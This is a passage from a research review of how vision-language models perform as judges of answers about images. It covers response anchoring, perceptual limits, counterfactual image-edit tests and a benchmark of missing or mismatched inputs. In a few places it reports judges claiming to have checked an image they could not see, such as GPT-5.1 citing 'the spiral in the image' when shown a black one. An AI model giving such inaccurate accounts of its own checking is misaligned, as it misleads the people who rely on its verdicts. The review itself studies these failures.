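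Pairwise judges had even more trouble with harmless changes, treating the two answers as equally good in only 12 to 23 percent of these pairs. If Khan and colleagues scored these pairs by the same rule as the others, Gemini with the plain prompt chose the original in 87 percent of pairs with a real error and 85 percent of pairs without one. Something in the wording, perhaps small signs of editing, would then explain much of Gemini's success, and the advantage of pairwise comparison would be weaker evidence of what judges can see.

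The layout of the visual evidence can also affect the verdict. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), judges evaluated recorded runs from MiniGrid, a simple simulated grid world. In one example, the verdict on the same run depended on whether the evidence was shown as a composite or in separate parts.

### Errors that the judge names and does not penalise

A judge's written justification can show that it noticed an error before it gave its score. Khan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read their Gemini judge's justifications and report whether the judge had identified any mistake. The judge sometimes pointed out a mistake but left the score unchanged, more often in single scoring than in pairwise comparison.

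These cases fit the view very well, since the judge found a fault but didn't reflect it in the verdict. But there were few of them, and counting them all as catches reduced the miss rate only slightly. For most missed errors, the justification didn't mention a mistake. The judge may have been unable to see the mistake, or it may never have checked for one. FOCUS can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't include a direct visual question like the one Park and colleagues used.

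More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Khan and colleagues reran their tests at low, medium and high reasoning settings, using prompts with both criteria and rules. With more reasoning, judges missed fewer errors when scoring text answers one at a time, but they generally did worse in pairwise comparisons.

Judges also seem to respond to how closely an answer matches the wording of a reference. When Khan and colleagues paraphrased the reference, the share of errors Gemini missed rose from 15.1 to 18.8 percent, and the share Qwen3.5 missed rose from 21.8 to 23.1 percent. The increases are small, but the reference was still correct and the image hadn't changed.

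### The case for perception as the bottleneck

A rival explanation is that judges approve false descriptions because they can't see the image well enough to tell that the descriptions are false. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with questions about text and symbols. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

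The 73 percent is a share of the wrong answers, not of all answers. It also depends on how Kelly and colleagues chose their questions. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if the failure would look absurd to a person. This selects for the remaining weaknesses of good models. The figure shows that many of those weaknesses are visual, but not how often a judge misreads an ordinary photograph.

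Harder tests show that current models have serious perceptual limits. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which includes GPT-6 Astra, every model failed on 61.8 percent of the counting questions and 37.2 percent of the text-recognition questions. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses tasks that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of the 85 problems, while people averaged 96.1 percent. A judge with these limits can't reliably verify a difficult count, even if the response doesn't influence its judgement.

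Researchers have also tried to find out what causes wrong answers. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), 53 percent of 8,573 failures came from perception, 41 percent from inferring something the image doesn't show outright, and 5 percent from abstract reasoning. *Lost in Perception* (2026) gave models verified captions to correct what they had misread in physics and geometry problems. With the captions, the models solved a substantial fraction of the problems they had failed, but not all of them. This improvement is better evidence of a perceptual cause than sorting errors by type.

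*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) suggests the opposite. It estimates how much error would remain if models and the amount of visual detail they receive grew without limit. The average remaining error was 0.155 for reasoning tasks and 0.073 for perception tasks. The median was close to zero for both, so the difference comes from a minority of tasks where error remains high.

In FOCUS, judges using single scoring did worst on visual grounding, which covers objects, colours and positions, and on semantic interpretation, which covers context and cultural cues. They did better on visual reasoning, which includes errors in counts and charts, although these should be the hardest errors to catch if perception were the main limit on judging. This is only modest evidence against the perceptual account, because the categories are mixed. Visual reasoning also includes some errors that a reader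 could catch without the image, such as the claim that wet ground causes rain. Visual grounding includes answers that leave out a detail or use a vaguer word, which a judge might reasonably not penalise.

Each account probably explains different errors. Perception limits what a judge can check when the response depends on a hard count, small print or a complicated layout. But weak perception is a poor explanation when a judge correctly reports that a car is red and then accepts a response that calls it blue. Park and colleagues found many errors of both kinds in the same two judges.

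### What happens when text and image disagree

Research on models that answer questions examines more closely how a model can perceive an image correctly but not answer accordingly. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 493 images of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The models favoured the colour in the image over the usual one in 58 to 96 percent of cases.

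A model that answers "yellow" when shown a blue banana may have failed to encode the blue, or may have encoded it but relied on prior knowledge about bananas instead. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared each model's internal activity for the blue banana with its activity for a normal one. The difference was about as large when the model went on to favour yellow as when it favoured blue. Simple classifiers trained on this activity could also recover the visual information about equally well in both cases. So the model had encoded the visual information, and the failure came later, when it weighed that information against prior knowledge.

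They also replaced the model's internal activity for the blue banana with its activity for the yellow one, partway through processing. This switched 60 to 84 percent of answers from blue to yellow, and nearly all of the effect came from the parts that represent the image. The result confirms that the answer depends on visual information at that stage, but it is weaker evidence about why models fail, because a model given the activity for a yellow banana should answer yellow.

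The case for a later failure therefore rests mainly on the comparison of internal activity and the classifiers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers might detect something correlated with the colour instead of the colour itself. A classifier may also extract information that the model cannot use effectively. When the researchers adjusted the models' early processing to favour the image, accuracy, which started between 84 and 88 percent, rose by at most 3.8 points.

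In that experiment the image competes with the model's expectations. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, added misleading text. For each of 499 pictures of odd scenes, they had Gemini 3 Flash write a question and a false sentence supporting the answer common sense would suggest. They tested models with the image alone, with the image and the false sentence together, and in two steps. In the two-step version, the model first described the image without seeing the sentence. A second call then answered using the description and the sentence, but not the image. The table shows accuracy in percent.

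| Model | Image only | Image and false text together | Description first, then text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 66.7 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 68.0 |

GPT-5.1 got only 7.9 percent right with the false sentence in view, even though it was instructed to give priority to the image. Yet a second call that used GPT-5.1's own descriptions, without the image, got 84.2 percent right, so the model could evidently see most of what it needed.

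Hiding the false sentence from the first step accounts for only part of that difference, about 20 points. When Lai and Huang let the first step see the sentence too, the two-step version still reached 63.7 percent. The second call also had instructions to trust a confident description over text that contradicted it, a rule that works well when the text is always false.

GPT-5.1 was also the only model that did worse with the false text than with the image alone. The other five improved, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 44 points. The prompts may partly explain these gains, because only the prompt with the text stressed the image. A false sentence can also indicate which part of the scene the question is about. GPT-5.1's collapse depended on who wrote the false text. When GPT-4o rewrote it for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0 percent with image and text together.

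### From answering questions to judging

These conflict studies show that a model can have the right visual information and still give an answer that contradicts it. This makes response anchoring in judges more plausible, but the studies' numbers don't apply to ordinary judging. The banana experiment included no written claim that the banana was yellow, so it can't show how strongly a written claim would compete with the image. Lai and Huang did supply a written claim, but common sense supported it. In ordinary judging, a false response might say there are four hats instead of five, and common sense doesn't favour either number.

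Judging also differs from answering a question. A model answering a question can reasonably treat accompanying text as help, while a judge has to decide whether the text is any good, which ought to make it more suspicious. In pairwise comparison, the two responses may also contradict each other, so the judge can infer that at least one is wrong and often where to look.

The direct evidence for response anchoring in judges is therefore narrower than the literature on conflicts might suggest. It comes mainly from Park and colleagues' two small models and from the few FOCUS cases in which Gemini identified a mistake but did not penalise it. Researchers could test how far the same fault explains stronger judges' errors by asking GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 about the exact detail behind each error it missed in FOCUS, repeatedly and without showing it the response.

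## The view that the tests make judges look blinder than they are

Most of the tests so far change the answer or remove the image. Khanbayov and Kurban keep the answer and change the image so that a false answer becomes true. They argue that a judge whose verdict stays the same has often still used the image, and that auditors who assume it ignored the image will discard judges that do use it.

### Making a false answer true

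Suppose a user asks how high a bar in a chart is, and the bar stands at 40. The test has four steps:

1. The researchers take a correct answer, with its reasoning, which gives the height as 40.
2. They copy it and change that one visual claim to 60. The text stays fluent, so that only the image can show the claim to be false.
3. They edit the chart so that the bar really does stand at 60.
4. The judge scores the altered answer twice, once with the original chart and once with the edited one. A cut-off turns each score into an acceptance or a rejection.

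The altered answer is false for the original chart and true for the edited one, so a judge that uses the image should go from rejecting it to accepting it. Some verdicts change for no good reason, though. To allow for this, the researchers also save the original image in a slightly different form, with the same content, and count how many verdicts change then. The *Verdict Grounding Score* is the difference:

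Grounding score = share of verdicts that change when the edit reverses the truth − share that change after a harmless edit

A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one whose verdict always changes with the image scores 1. The score measures whether a judge uses the image, not whether its verdict is right. A judge that was always wrong would also score 1, because its verdict would change every time.

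The second measure, the *grounded-error detection rate*, uses the original image. It is the share of items on which the judge scores the correct answer above the altered one. A judge that couldn't see the image would do this about half the time by chance, or less often if it gave many pairs equal scores.

### Why a low grounding score is ambiguous

A judge that rejects the altered answer both times may have ignored both charts and disliked something in the wording, or it may have looked at both charts and still read the edited bar as 40. The grounding score is the same in either case.

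The score reflects the reading behind the verdict, which can differ from what the model encodes internally. If a model encodes a banana's blue color but still answers "yellow", as in the experiments by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, Khanbayov and Kurban count that as a missed edit, just as if the model had never registered the change.

Models miss edits that people find obvious. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduces 554 pairs of images, each with one normal image and one edited to show an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears. People answered correctly on 98.9 percent of the normal images and 97.5 percent of the edited ones. Average accuracy for 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, fell from 91.6 percent on the normal images to 49.5 percent on the edited ones. About three-quarters of the errors on edited images gave the usual count,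 so most were not random miscounts.

These models were using the images. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the animal's name in the question with a general word like "animal", accuracy barely changed, so the models must have recognised the animal in the picture and then recalled how many ears it usually has. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small Qwen model answered correctly on 138 normal images but on only 6 edited ones, and kept its original answer for 131 of the 138. A judge that worked this way would have a grounding score near zero, even though its verdicts depended on the image.

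Text can also keep a model from detecting that an image has changed. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about an image, then swapped it for a similar one with a different answer and had the models continue from a phrase like "Wait, let me check the image again". The largest Qwen3-VL reasoning model got 88.8 percent right when it saw only the second image, but 34.1 percent after a swap. When a user's message told it to look again, its accuracy rose to 85.4 percent. A judge receives the answer together with an instruction to evaluate it, so its situation may be closer to that of the model with the user's message. Khanbayov and Kurban have not tested whether an explicit instruction to look would raise their judges' scores.

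A third possibility is that the edit itself failed. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), a manual check of 141 automated edits and their descriptions found 87.9 percent correct. At that error rate, even a perfect judge might score only about 0.88. Faulty edits are unlikely to matter much for Khanbayov and Kurban's two main datasets, because human reviewers accepted all 50 edits they checked in each. Khanbayov and Kurban dropped another dataset that failed the same check.

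### Working out how many edits the judge missed

Khanbayov and Kurban show how to estimate the missed edits from measurements the test already provides. Let *a* be the share of original images in which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, and *b* the same share for edited images.

With the original chart, a judge that reads the bar as 40 gives the correct answer a higher score than the altered one. If it reads the bar as 45, it scores both answers as equally wrong. The detection rate therefore equals *a*.

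Now take the altered answer, which gives the height as 60. The judge rejects it with the original chart, and accepts it with the edited chart only if it reads the bar as 60. The share of verdicts that change is therefore *b*, and the grounding score is *b* minus the changes after a harmless edit. Subtracting the grounding score from the detection rate gives:

detection rate − grounding score = *a* − *b* + changes after a harmless edit

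Rearranged, this is the identity:

missed-edit rate (*a* − *b*) = detection rate − grounding score − changes after a harmless edit

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the missed-edit rate averaged over four datasets is 0.87 − 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.14. For Llama 3.2 Vision, the rate is 1.00 − 0.00 − 0.00 = 1.00 on ScienceQA, where the images are maps of the United States with one state highlighted and the question asks for that state's capital. If the identity holds, Llama read every original map correctly and missed every edit.

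The name "missed-edit rate" is slightly misleading, because it is a difference between two rates. A judge may misread some originals but read the edited versions correctly, and these cases cancel out some of the edits it missed. Gemini's net rate is 0.14, but it may have misread up to 27 percent of the edited images.

The identity also needs several assumptions:

- The image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of the detail matches the answer's claim.
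- Apart from that match, the judge scores the correct and altered answers in the same way, so nothing in the wording favours either.
- When the judge misreads the original image, it never happens to read exactly the false value in the altered answer.
- Any randomness in the judge is the same for every version of the image. This holds for the open models in the study, but Khanbayov and Kurban couldn't check it for the commercial ones.

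If these hold, the grounding score can exceed the detection rate only when the edit makes the detail easier to read. Otherwise, the score may understate but not overstate how well the judge reads the original images. A low score would then be a *false alarm* if the judge's detection rate were better than a blind judge could achieve.

### Nine judges and six false alarms

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on 100 items from ChartQA, 104 from HallusionBench (a test of visual illusions and hallucinations), 16 from MathVista and 22 from ScienceQA. This gives 36 combinations of judge and dataset. They treat ChartQA and HallusionBench as the main evidence because the other two samples are small. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

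| Judge | Grounding score | Detection rate | Missed-edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
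| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

VisualPRM is a trained reward model that scores reasoning step by step, and the others are general-purpose models. The models' ranking depends on the measure. Qwen2.5-VL comes third by grounding score but seventh by detection rate.

Judges mostly reacted to the content of the images. On average, 41 percent of verdicts changed when an edit reversed the truth, compared with 3.8 percent after a harmless edit. Khanbayov and Kurban checked that judges weren't simply noticing signs of editing. They used the same editing tool on an irrelevant part of the image and recalculated eight judges' grounding scores with these edits as the harmless comparison. The scores changed by only 0.025 on average.

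The detection rate was at least as high as the grounding score in 35 of the 36 combinations, and higher in all 18 from the two main datasets. The one exception had only 16 items. Khanbayov and Kurban had seen this pattern before they worked out the theory behind it, so they wrote down a prediction and then tested it on a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The pattern held on all four datasets.

To count false alarms, they imagined an auditor who rejects any judge with a grounding score below 0.20. In six cases, the rejected judge had a detection rate above 0.50, the most they would expect from a blind judge. They also ran five open judges without images, which gives a more practical idea of how well a judge can do from text alone. The last column shows the best of their results on each dataset.

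| Judge and dataset | Grounding score | Detection rate | Best detection rate without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision, ScienceQA | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HallusionBench | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| InternVL3, HallusionBench | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| InternVL3, MathVista | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, HallusionBench | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, ChartQA | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

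### Being better than blind is a low bar

Only the first two of these cases exceed 0.64, the best result that any judge achieved without images. Llama detected the error in 51 of 100 charts, and InternVL3 in 9 of 16 MathVista items, which could easily be luck. A threshold of 0.50 isn't always too lenient, because a blind judge that often gave both answers the same score would detect well under half of the errors. For a judge with many ties, 0.51 might therefore be evidence that it used the image.

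Even a detection rate that is clearly better than blind shows only that the judge uses the image some of the time. Suppose a judge uses the image correctly on 15 percent of items and goes by the wording on the rest, where it favours the correct answer half the time. Its grounding score would be 0.15, and its detection rate would be 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 have almost exactly these scores on HallusionBench. The identity gives both models a missed-edit rate of about 0.40, but the imaginary judge misses no edits on the items where it uses the image. It ignores the image on the other 85 percent, so an auditor would be right to conclude that it mostly ignores the image.

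The identity goes wrong here because it assumes that the wording favours neither answer. If that were true, a judge without the image would score the two answers equally every time and have a detection rate of zero. The open judges reached detection rates of up to 0.64 without images, so the wording leads them to score the answers differently. Some of the detection rate therefore comes from luck or a clue in the text, which makes the missed-edit rate too high.

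It is hard to say how large the overestimate is. When GPT-4o doesn't use the image, it probably gives many pairs equal scores instead of guessing. If it always guessed in those cases, its average detection rate of 0.65 would mean it used the image on only 30 percent of items, but its verdict followed the edit more often than that.

The test on the new judge is inconclusive, because a judge that guesses half the time would also have a higher detection rate than grounding score. Qwen3-VL's detection rates were also only 0.21 on ChartQA, 0.45 on HallusionBench and 0.38 on MathVista, too low to pass Khanbayov and Kurban's threshold for showing that a judge isn't blind.

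Gemini 3.5 Flash is better evidence that some judges use the image more than their reputation suggests. Its grounding score was at least 0.55 on every dataset, and 1.00 on ScienceQA. Even without a correction for missed edits, these scores are high enough to show that it uses the image. The other eight judges are about a generation older.

### The trouble with the clearest example

Khanbayov and Kurban's most striking false alarm is Llama on ScienceQA, with perfect detection and a grounding score of zero. They concede that the cut-off between accepting and rejecting an answer hides part of what happened. Llama's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10 after the edit, but individual scores seldom crossed the cut-off, so the verdict usually stayed the same. The grounding score therefore understates Llama's reaction to the image, and the identity wrongly explains all of these cases as missed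 edits.

The fall from 8.2 to 6.5 is also odd. The edit makes the altered answer true, so that answer's score should rise. If these are the altered answer's scores, Llama's score moved in the wrong direction. The fall makes sense if they are scores for the originally correct answer, which the edit makes false, but the grounding score doesn't use that answer.

Khanbayov and Kurban also asked the open judges to report the detail directly, and their accuracy should match the detection rate. For Llama on ScienceQA, the two differed by 0.86. With a detection rate of 1.00, that would mean Llama reported the detail correctly for only about 14 percent of the original maps. They attribute this gap to the cut-off, but the detection rate compares the scores of two answers and doesn't depend on whether either score crosses the cut-off. So Llama's perfect detection rate may not mean that it could read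 the maps.

Whether this case is a false alarm also depends on what the judge is for. Llama's accept-or-reject verdicts on ScienceQA never changed when the researchers blanked the image or replaced it. An auditor would be right to reject Llama as a filter for wrong answers. It might still be useful for choosing between two answers, because it always scored the correct one higher.

This split between ranking and scoring is common. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with human ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. The judges matched the human rating exactly only 32 to 34 percent of the time. They often gave a score near 3 to answers that people had rated 1, and they underrated the best answers. A judge that squeezes its scores towards the middle can still rank answers correctly while leaving them all on the same side of a cut-off.

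### Yes-or-no details and larger edits

Two of the datasets, HallusionBench and MathVista, use details with only two possible values. If the correct answer says that one bar is taller than another, the altered answer says that it isn't. A judge that misreads the chart must then read it as the false claim describes, which breaks the third assumption. The identity no longer gives the missed-edit rate, and the detection rate need not be higher than the grounding score, though it was at least as high in 17 of the 18 combinations from these datasets. A high detection rate can still show that a judge isn't blind, but not that missed edits explain the low grounding score.

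Judges also had a bias on MathVista unrelated to the image. Three of the four open general-purpose models scored correct "yes" answers at about 7 to 9 out of 10, but correct "no" answers at only about 3 to 5.

Four of the six false alarms come from these two datasets. Llama produced the other two, one on ScienceQA, which has 22 items, and one on ChartQA, where Llama's detection rate was no better than chance. The strongest theoretical claims depend on ChartQA because it is the only dataset that is fairly large and doesn't have the yes-or-no problem.

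ChartQA also allowed Khanbayov and Kurban to test their explanation more directly. If judges miss edits because the changes are hard to see, larger changes to a bar should alter their verdicts more often. They tested four open judges on 511 edited charts. For three, larger edits had no such effect. The fourth showed a statistically significant trend, but its grounding score varied by less than 0.03 across edit sizes.

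Khanbayov and Kurban report this as a null result, and it weakens the idea that low scores come from edits that are hard to see. There is also no obvious reason why a bar edited from 40 to 60 would be harder to read than the original. Judges may be overlooking the bars whatever their size, or the gap between the two measures may come mainly from lucky detections and the cut-off.

### Do missed edits matter?

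Khanbayov and Kurban point out that judges normally work with unedited images, so the detection rate reflects normal use better than the grounding score does. This is a good reason to report the detection rate. But an unedited image can make it harder to tell whether a judge looked closely, because the right answer is often the expected one.

In *CounterCount*, Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate of the 16 models on normal images, at 96.9 percent, but scored only 47.5 percent on edited ones. An earlier test in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Every model answered correctly for all the original images, but average accuracy fell to 25.11 percent when the image showed a different number of legs.

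If an answer gives an ordinary dog five legs, a judge with this habit will reject it without having to count the legs in the photograph, and its detection rate will look excellent. The same judge might accept an answer that says a dog has four legs when the photograph has been edited to show three. Missing the edit is a fault here, because the judge would make the same mistake with an unedited photograph of an unusual animal.

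Familiar photographs cause similar errors. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) erased public figures from well-known pictures and asked models who appeared in them. Kimi-K3 still named the missing person in 62.1 percent of its responses. Another test replaced a face. Even when Kimi-K3 rejected the new face shown alone, it called the full edited photograph authentic 63.6 percent of the time. Giving 21 models the true event and date helped them recognise the forgeries only when the image was cropped to hide the familiar composition.

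These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, and famous photographs encourage recall far more than an ordinary bar chart does. But the results show why a good detection rate can't replace the edited-image test. Khanbayov and Kurban advise reporting both, which makes sense even if their identity doesn't hold exactly.

### A blank image and a wrong image

Tests that remove the image have a different problem. A judge that often changes its verdict when the image is blank may be responding to the missing image while making little use of what a normal image shows. To check for this, Khanbayov and Kurban compared how often verdicts changed after they blanked the image and after they replaced it with one from another item.

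| Judge | Verdicts changed by a blank image | Verdicts changed by a wrong image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 67% |
| **Average of these four proprietary judges** | **77%** | **57%** |
| **Average of four open general-purpose judges** | **24%** | **41%** |

The proprietary judges reacted more to a blank image on average, while the open judges reacted more to a wrong one. Khanbayov and Kurban take the proprietary pattern as a sign that a judge responds more to the presence of an image than to its content. But much of the difference comes from Claude. Without Claude, the proprietary averages are 73 percent for a blank image and 65 percent for a wrong one. GPT-4o, like the open judges, reacted more to a wrong image.

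Even a perfect judge wouldn't change every verdict when shown the wrong image, so a smaller reaction isn't always a fault. If a judge has correctly rejected a false claim about one chart, it should usually still reject that claim when shown a different chart. With yes-or-no questions, a correct answer may also happen to be true of the new image.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite pattern for two of the same models. They measured how far a judge's score fell, as a share of the largest possible fall. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average was 0.42 with a black image and 0.76 with an unrelated one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on, the averages were 0.56 and 0.91.

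Two differences between the studies could explain this. Lee and colleagues measured drops in score, while Khanbayov and Kurban counted changes in accept-or-reject verdicts, and their wrong images may also have been harder to spot. If one bar chart is swapped for another, the answer could still plausibly describe it, while an unrelated photograph often makes the mismatch obvious.

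## What judges do when an input is missing, mismatched or irrelevant

Lee and colleagues tested black and unrelated images as part of MM-JudgeBias, a benchmark of 1,804 items. A judge scores the same response twice from 1 to 10, first with the original query and image and then after the researchers have removed, swapped or added something. A judge that integrates the query, image and response should lower its score when one of them is missing or no longer fits, so a score that stays high is a sign of compositional bias.

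### Nine changes and two measures

Five of the nine changes remove an input or replace it with one from another item. Bias-Deviation measures how far the score falls, as a share of the furthest it could fall:

Bias-Deviation = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change. A score that falls from 9 to 3 has fallen 6 of a possible 8 points, so its Bias-Deviation is 0.75. A rise counts as 0, and the average leaves out responses that originally scored 1 because their scores can't fall.

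The other four changes shouldn't affect the verdict. Bias-Conformity measures how little the score moves in either direction:

Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

The denominator is the largest change the scale allows from the original score. A score of 8 could fall by 7 points or rise by 2, so the denominator is 7, and a change from 8 to 6 gives 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. A perfect judge would get 1 on both measures.

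The averages below cover 26 models, four of which ran both with and without reasoning.

| Change | Measure | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Black image instead of the real one | Deviation | 0.287 |
| No query | Deviation | 0.317 |
| No query and a black image | Deviation | 0.547 |
| Unrelated query | Deviation | 0.976 |
| Unrelated image | Deviation | 0.516 |
| Detailed caption of the image added to the query | Conformity | 0.856 |
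| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | Conformity | 0.905 |
| Same image with altered colours, quality or orientation | Conformity | 0.835 |
| Query or keywords printed on the image | Conformity | 0.874 |

At these averages, a response that originally scored 9 would score about 6.7 with a black image, 4.6 with neither query nor image, and 1.2 with an unrelated query. Each change was tested on its own set of about 200 items, so the small difference between the results for a black image and a missing query doesn't mean much.

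Random variation in a judge's scores is enough to push Bias-Deviation above zero, because the metric counts falls and ignores rises. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest result with a black image (0.049), and its scores had a variance of 0.5 between repeated runs. If that is the variance of repeated scores for the same item, and the two scores in each pair vary independently, the second score would be lower by about 0.4 points on average, counting rises as zero. From a starting score of 9, that alone gives a Bias-Deviation of 0.05, so GPT-4.1 mini may not have reacted to the black image at all.

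Lee and colleagues also average all nine results into an overall score, which can make a judge look much better than it is. A judge that gave every response the same score would get 0 for the first five changes and 1 for the other four, for an overall score of 0.44. If it also caught every unrelated query, it would get 0.56. GPT-4.1 mini (0.570), Qwen2.5-VL-72B (0.566) and InternVL3.5-8B (0.555) are all close to that, although these judges did give different scores to different responses.

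### Why a contradiction is easier to catch than a gap

Judges almost always catch an unrelated query, but they can do this without the image, by comparing the query with the response. In one item, the response gives a count of crabs in a food web, while the replacement query is about re-sorting a table.

When the query is missing, the response cannot contradict it. The judge can also often infer the query, because many responses repeat it. For example, one response states that the tag on the shirt with white text on a black background gives the size as medium. From this, a judge can guess the question and check the tag in the image. In another item, which has neither query nor image, the response explains that an angle inscribed in a semicircle is always a right angle. This is a theorem, so a judge can confirm it without either input. High scores for such responses are fairly reasonable,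 so the judges' results for missing inputs look worse than they should.

Judges also react more to an unrelated image than to a black one, and the same difference appears with explanations. When Cai and colleagues paired short answers with explanations taken from other items, all 14 judges became more inclined to reject the answers, and the share of correct answers they rejected rose by 30.7 percentage points. Explanations with no specific content caused only a small shift. The judges apparently respond much more to text that doesn't fit than to text that provides no support.

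Lee and colleagues' prompt probably makes the difference larger. They told judges to assess a response "strictly based on how well it follows the given instruction", where the instruction is the query. A response paired with an unrelated query clearly fails this test, but one paired with an unrelated image might pass if the judge reads the prompt literally.

In one published example, Qwen3-VL-30B judged a response to a query asking for the sum of two amounts in a financial report, but researchers had replaced the report with a photograph of elephants. The judge's output noted that the image showed elephants and no financial data, but stated that this didn't affect the task and praised the response for reading and adding the amounts correctly. This fits the view that judges process the image but base their verdicts on the response, since the output identified the mismatch but the verdict didn't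 reflect it.

GPT-5.1 failed differently on a puzzle about adding numbers along a spiral. It gave the response 10 out of 10 with both the real image and a black one. With the black image, its feedback still included the phrase "From the spiral in the image" when confirming the last few numbers the response had listed. GPT-5.1 may have simply repeated those numbers from the response as if it had checked them.

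Models also do this outside judging. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models without an image often describe one that would support their answer, and that these descriptions look no different from descriptions of real images. A judge's written feedback is therefore poor evidence that it used the image. The spiral case would count as response anchoring, as Park and colleagues define it, only if GPT-5.1 correctly described the black image when asked directly, which Lee and colleagues didn't test.

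### Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1

The averages cover very different judges. Lee and colleagues tested three flagship models from late 2025, all with reasoning turned on. The last row of the table shows the average over the four harmless changes.

| Change | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.912 | 0.680 | 0.192 |
| No query | 0.278 | 0.589 | 0.211 |
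| No query and a black image | 0.988 | 0.917 | 0.200 |
| Unrelated query | 0.982 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Unrelated image | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.296 |
| Harmless changes (conformity) | 0.926 | 0.897 | 0.912 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave nearly the lowest possible score when the image was unrelated. Their scores were about as stable as GPT-5.1's under harmless changes, so the low scores weren't just a result of greater volatility. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that multimodal judges decide mostly from the text.

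GPT-5.1 fits that claim much better. At its average drop, a response that scored 9 would still score 7.4 with no query and no image. Its result with an unrelated image is only a little higher than its result with a black one, although an unrelated image gives a judge a much clearer reason to give a low score.

Gemini 3 Pro reacted strongly to a black image but less than the average judge to a missing query. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the missing query. A judge can therefore be good at noticing that one input is missing and poor at noticing another, and the overall score would not show this. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same overall score (0.869), but Gemini 2.5 Pro's result for a missing query was 0.535, almost twice Gemini 3 Pro's.

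Some of the gap between developers may come from different scoring conventions. The prompt required a whole number from 1 to 10, so a judge had to give a score even if it detected that the image was missing. One judge might give a 1 because it can't confirm anything, and another might score the response as if it were accurate. But scoring conventions can't explain the spiral example, where GPT-5.1 reported evidence from a black image.

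### What size and reasoning change

Larger judges aren't reliably better at detecting missing or unrelated inputs. LLaVA-Critic, an open model trained to evaluate responses, comes in versions with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The larger version's scores were more stable under harmless changes, with an average conformity of 0.943 against 0.872. But they also changed less when they should have changed, with a Bias-Deviation of 0.147 against 0.238 for a black image and 0.250 against 0.452 for an unrelated one.

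Qwen2.5-VL seems to follow the same pattern. With a black image, its 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.141 and its 72-billion-parameter version scored 0.082. But the smaller model's scores varied nearly three times as much between runs, so its higher score may be noise. LLaVA-Critic's result is more convincing because it gave the same scores on every run. In the InternVL3.5 family, however, the 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one with both black and unrelated images.

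Reasoning has a clearer effect. Lee and colleagues ran four models both ways, and the table shows each result without and then with reasoning.

| Judge | Black image (deviation) | Unrelated image (deviation) | Image added to a text-only task (conformity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.539 → 0.680 | 0.973 → 0.959 | 0.814 → 0.925 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.445 → 0.556 | 0.862 → 0.905 | 0.834 → 0.921 |
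| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.278 → 0.291 | 0.818 → 0.809 | 0.888 → 0.943 |
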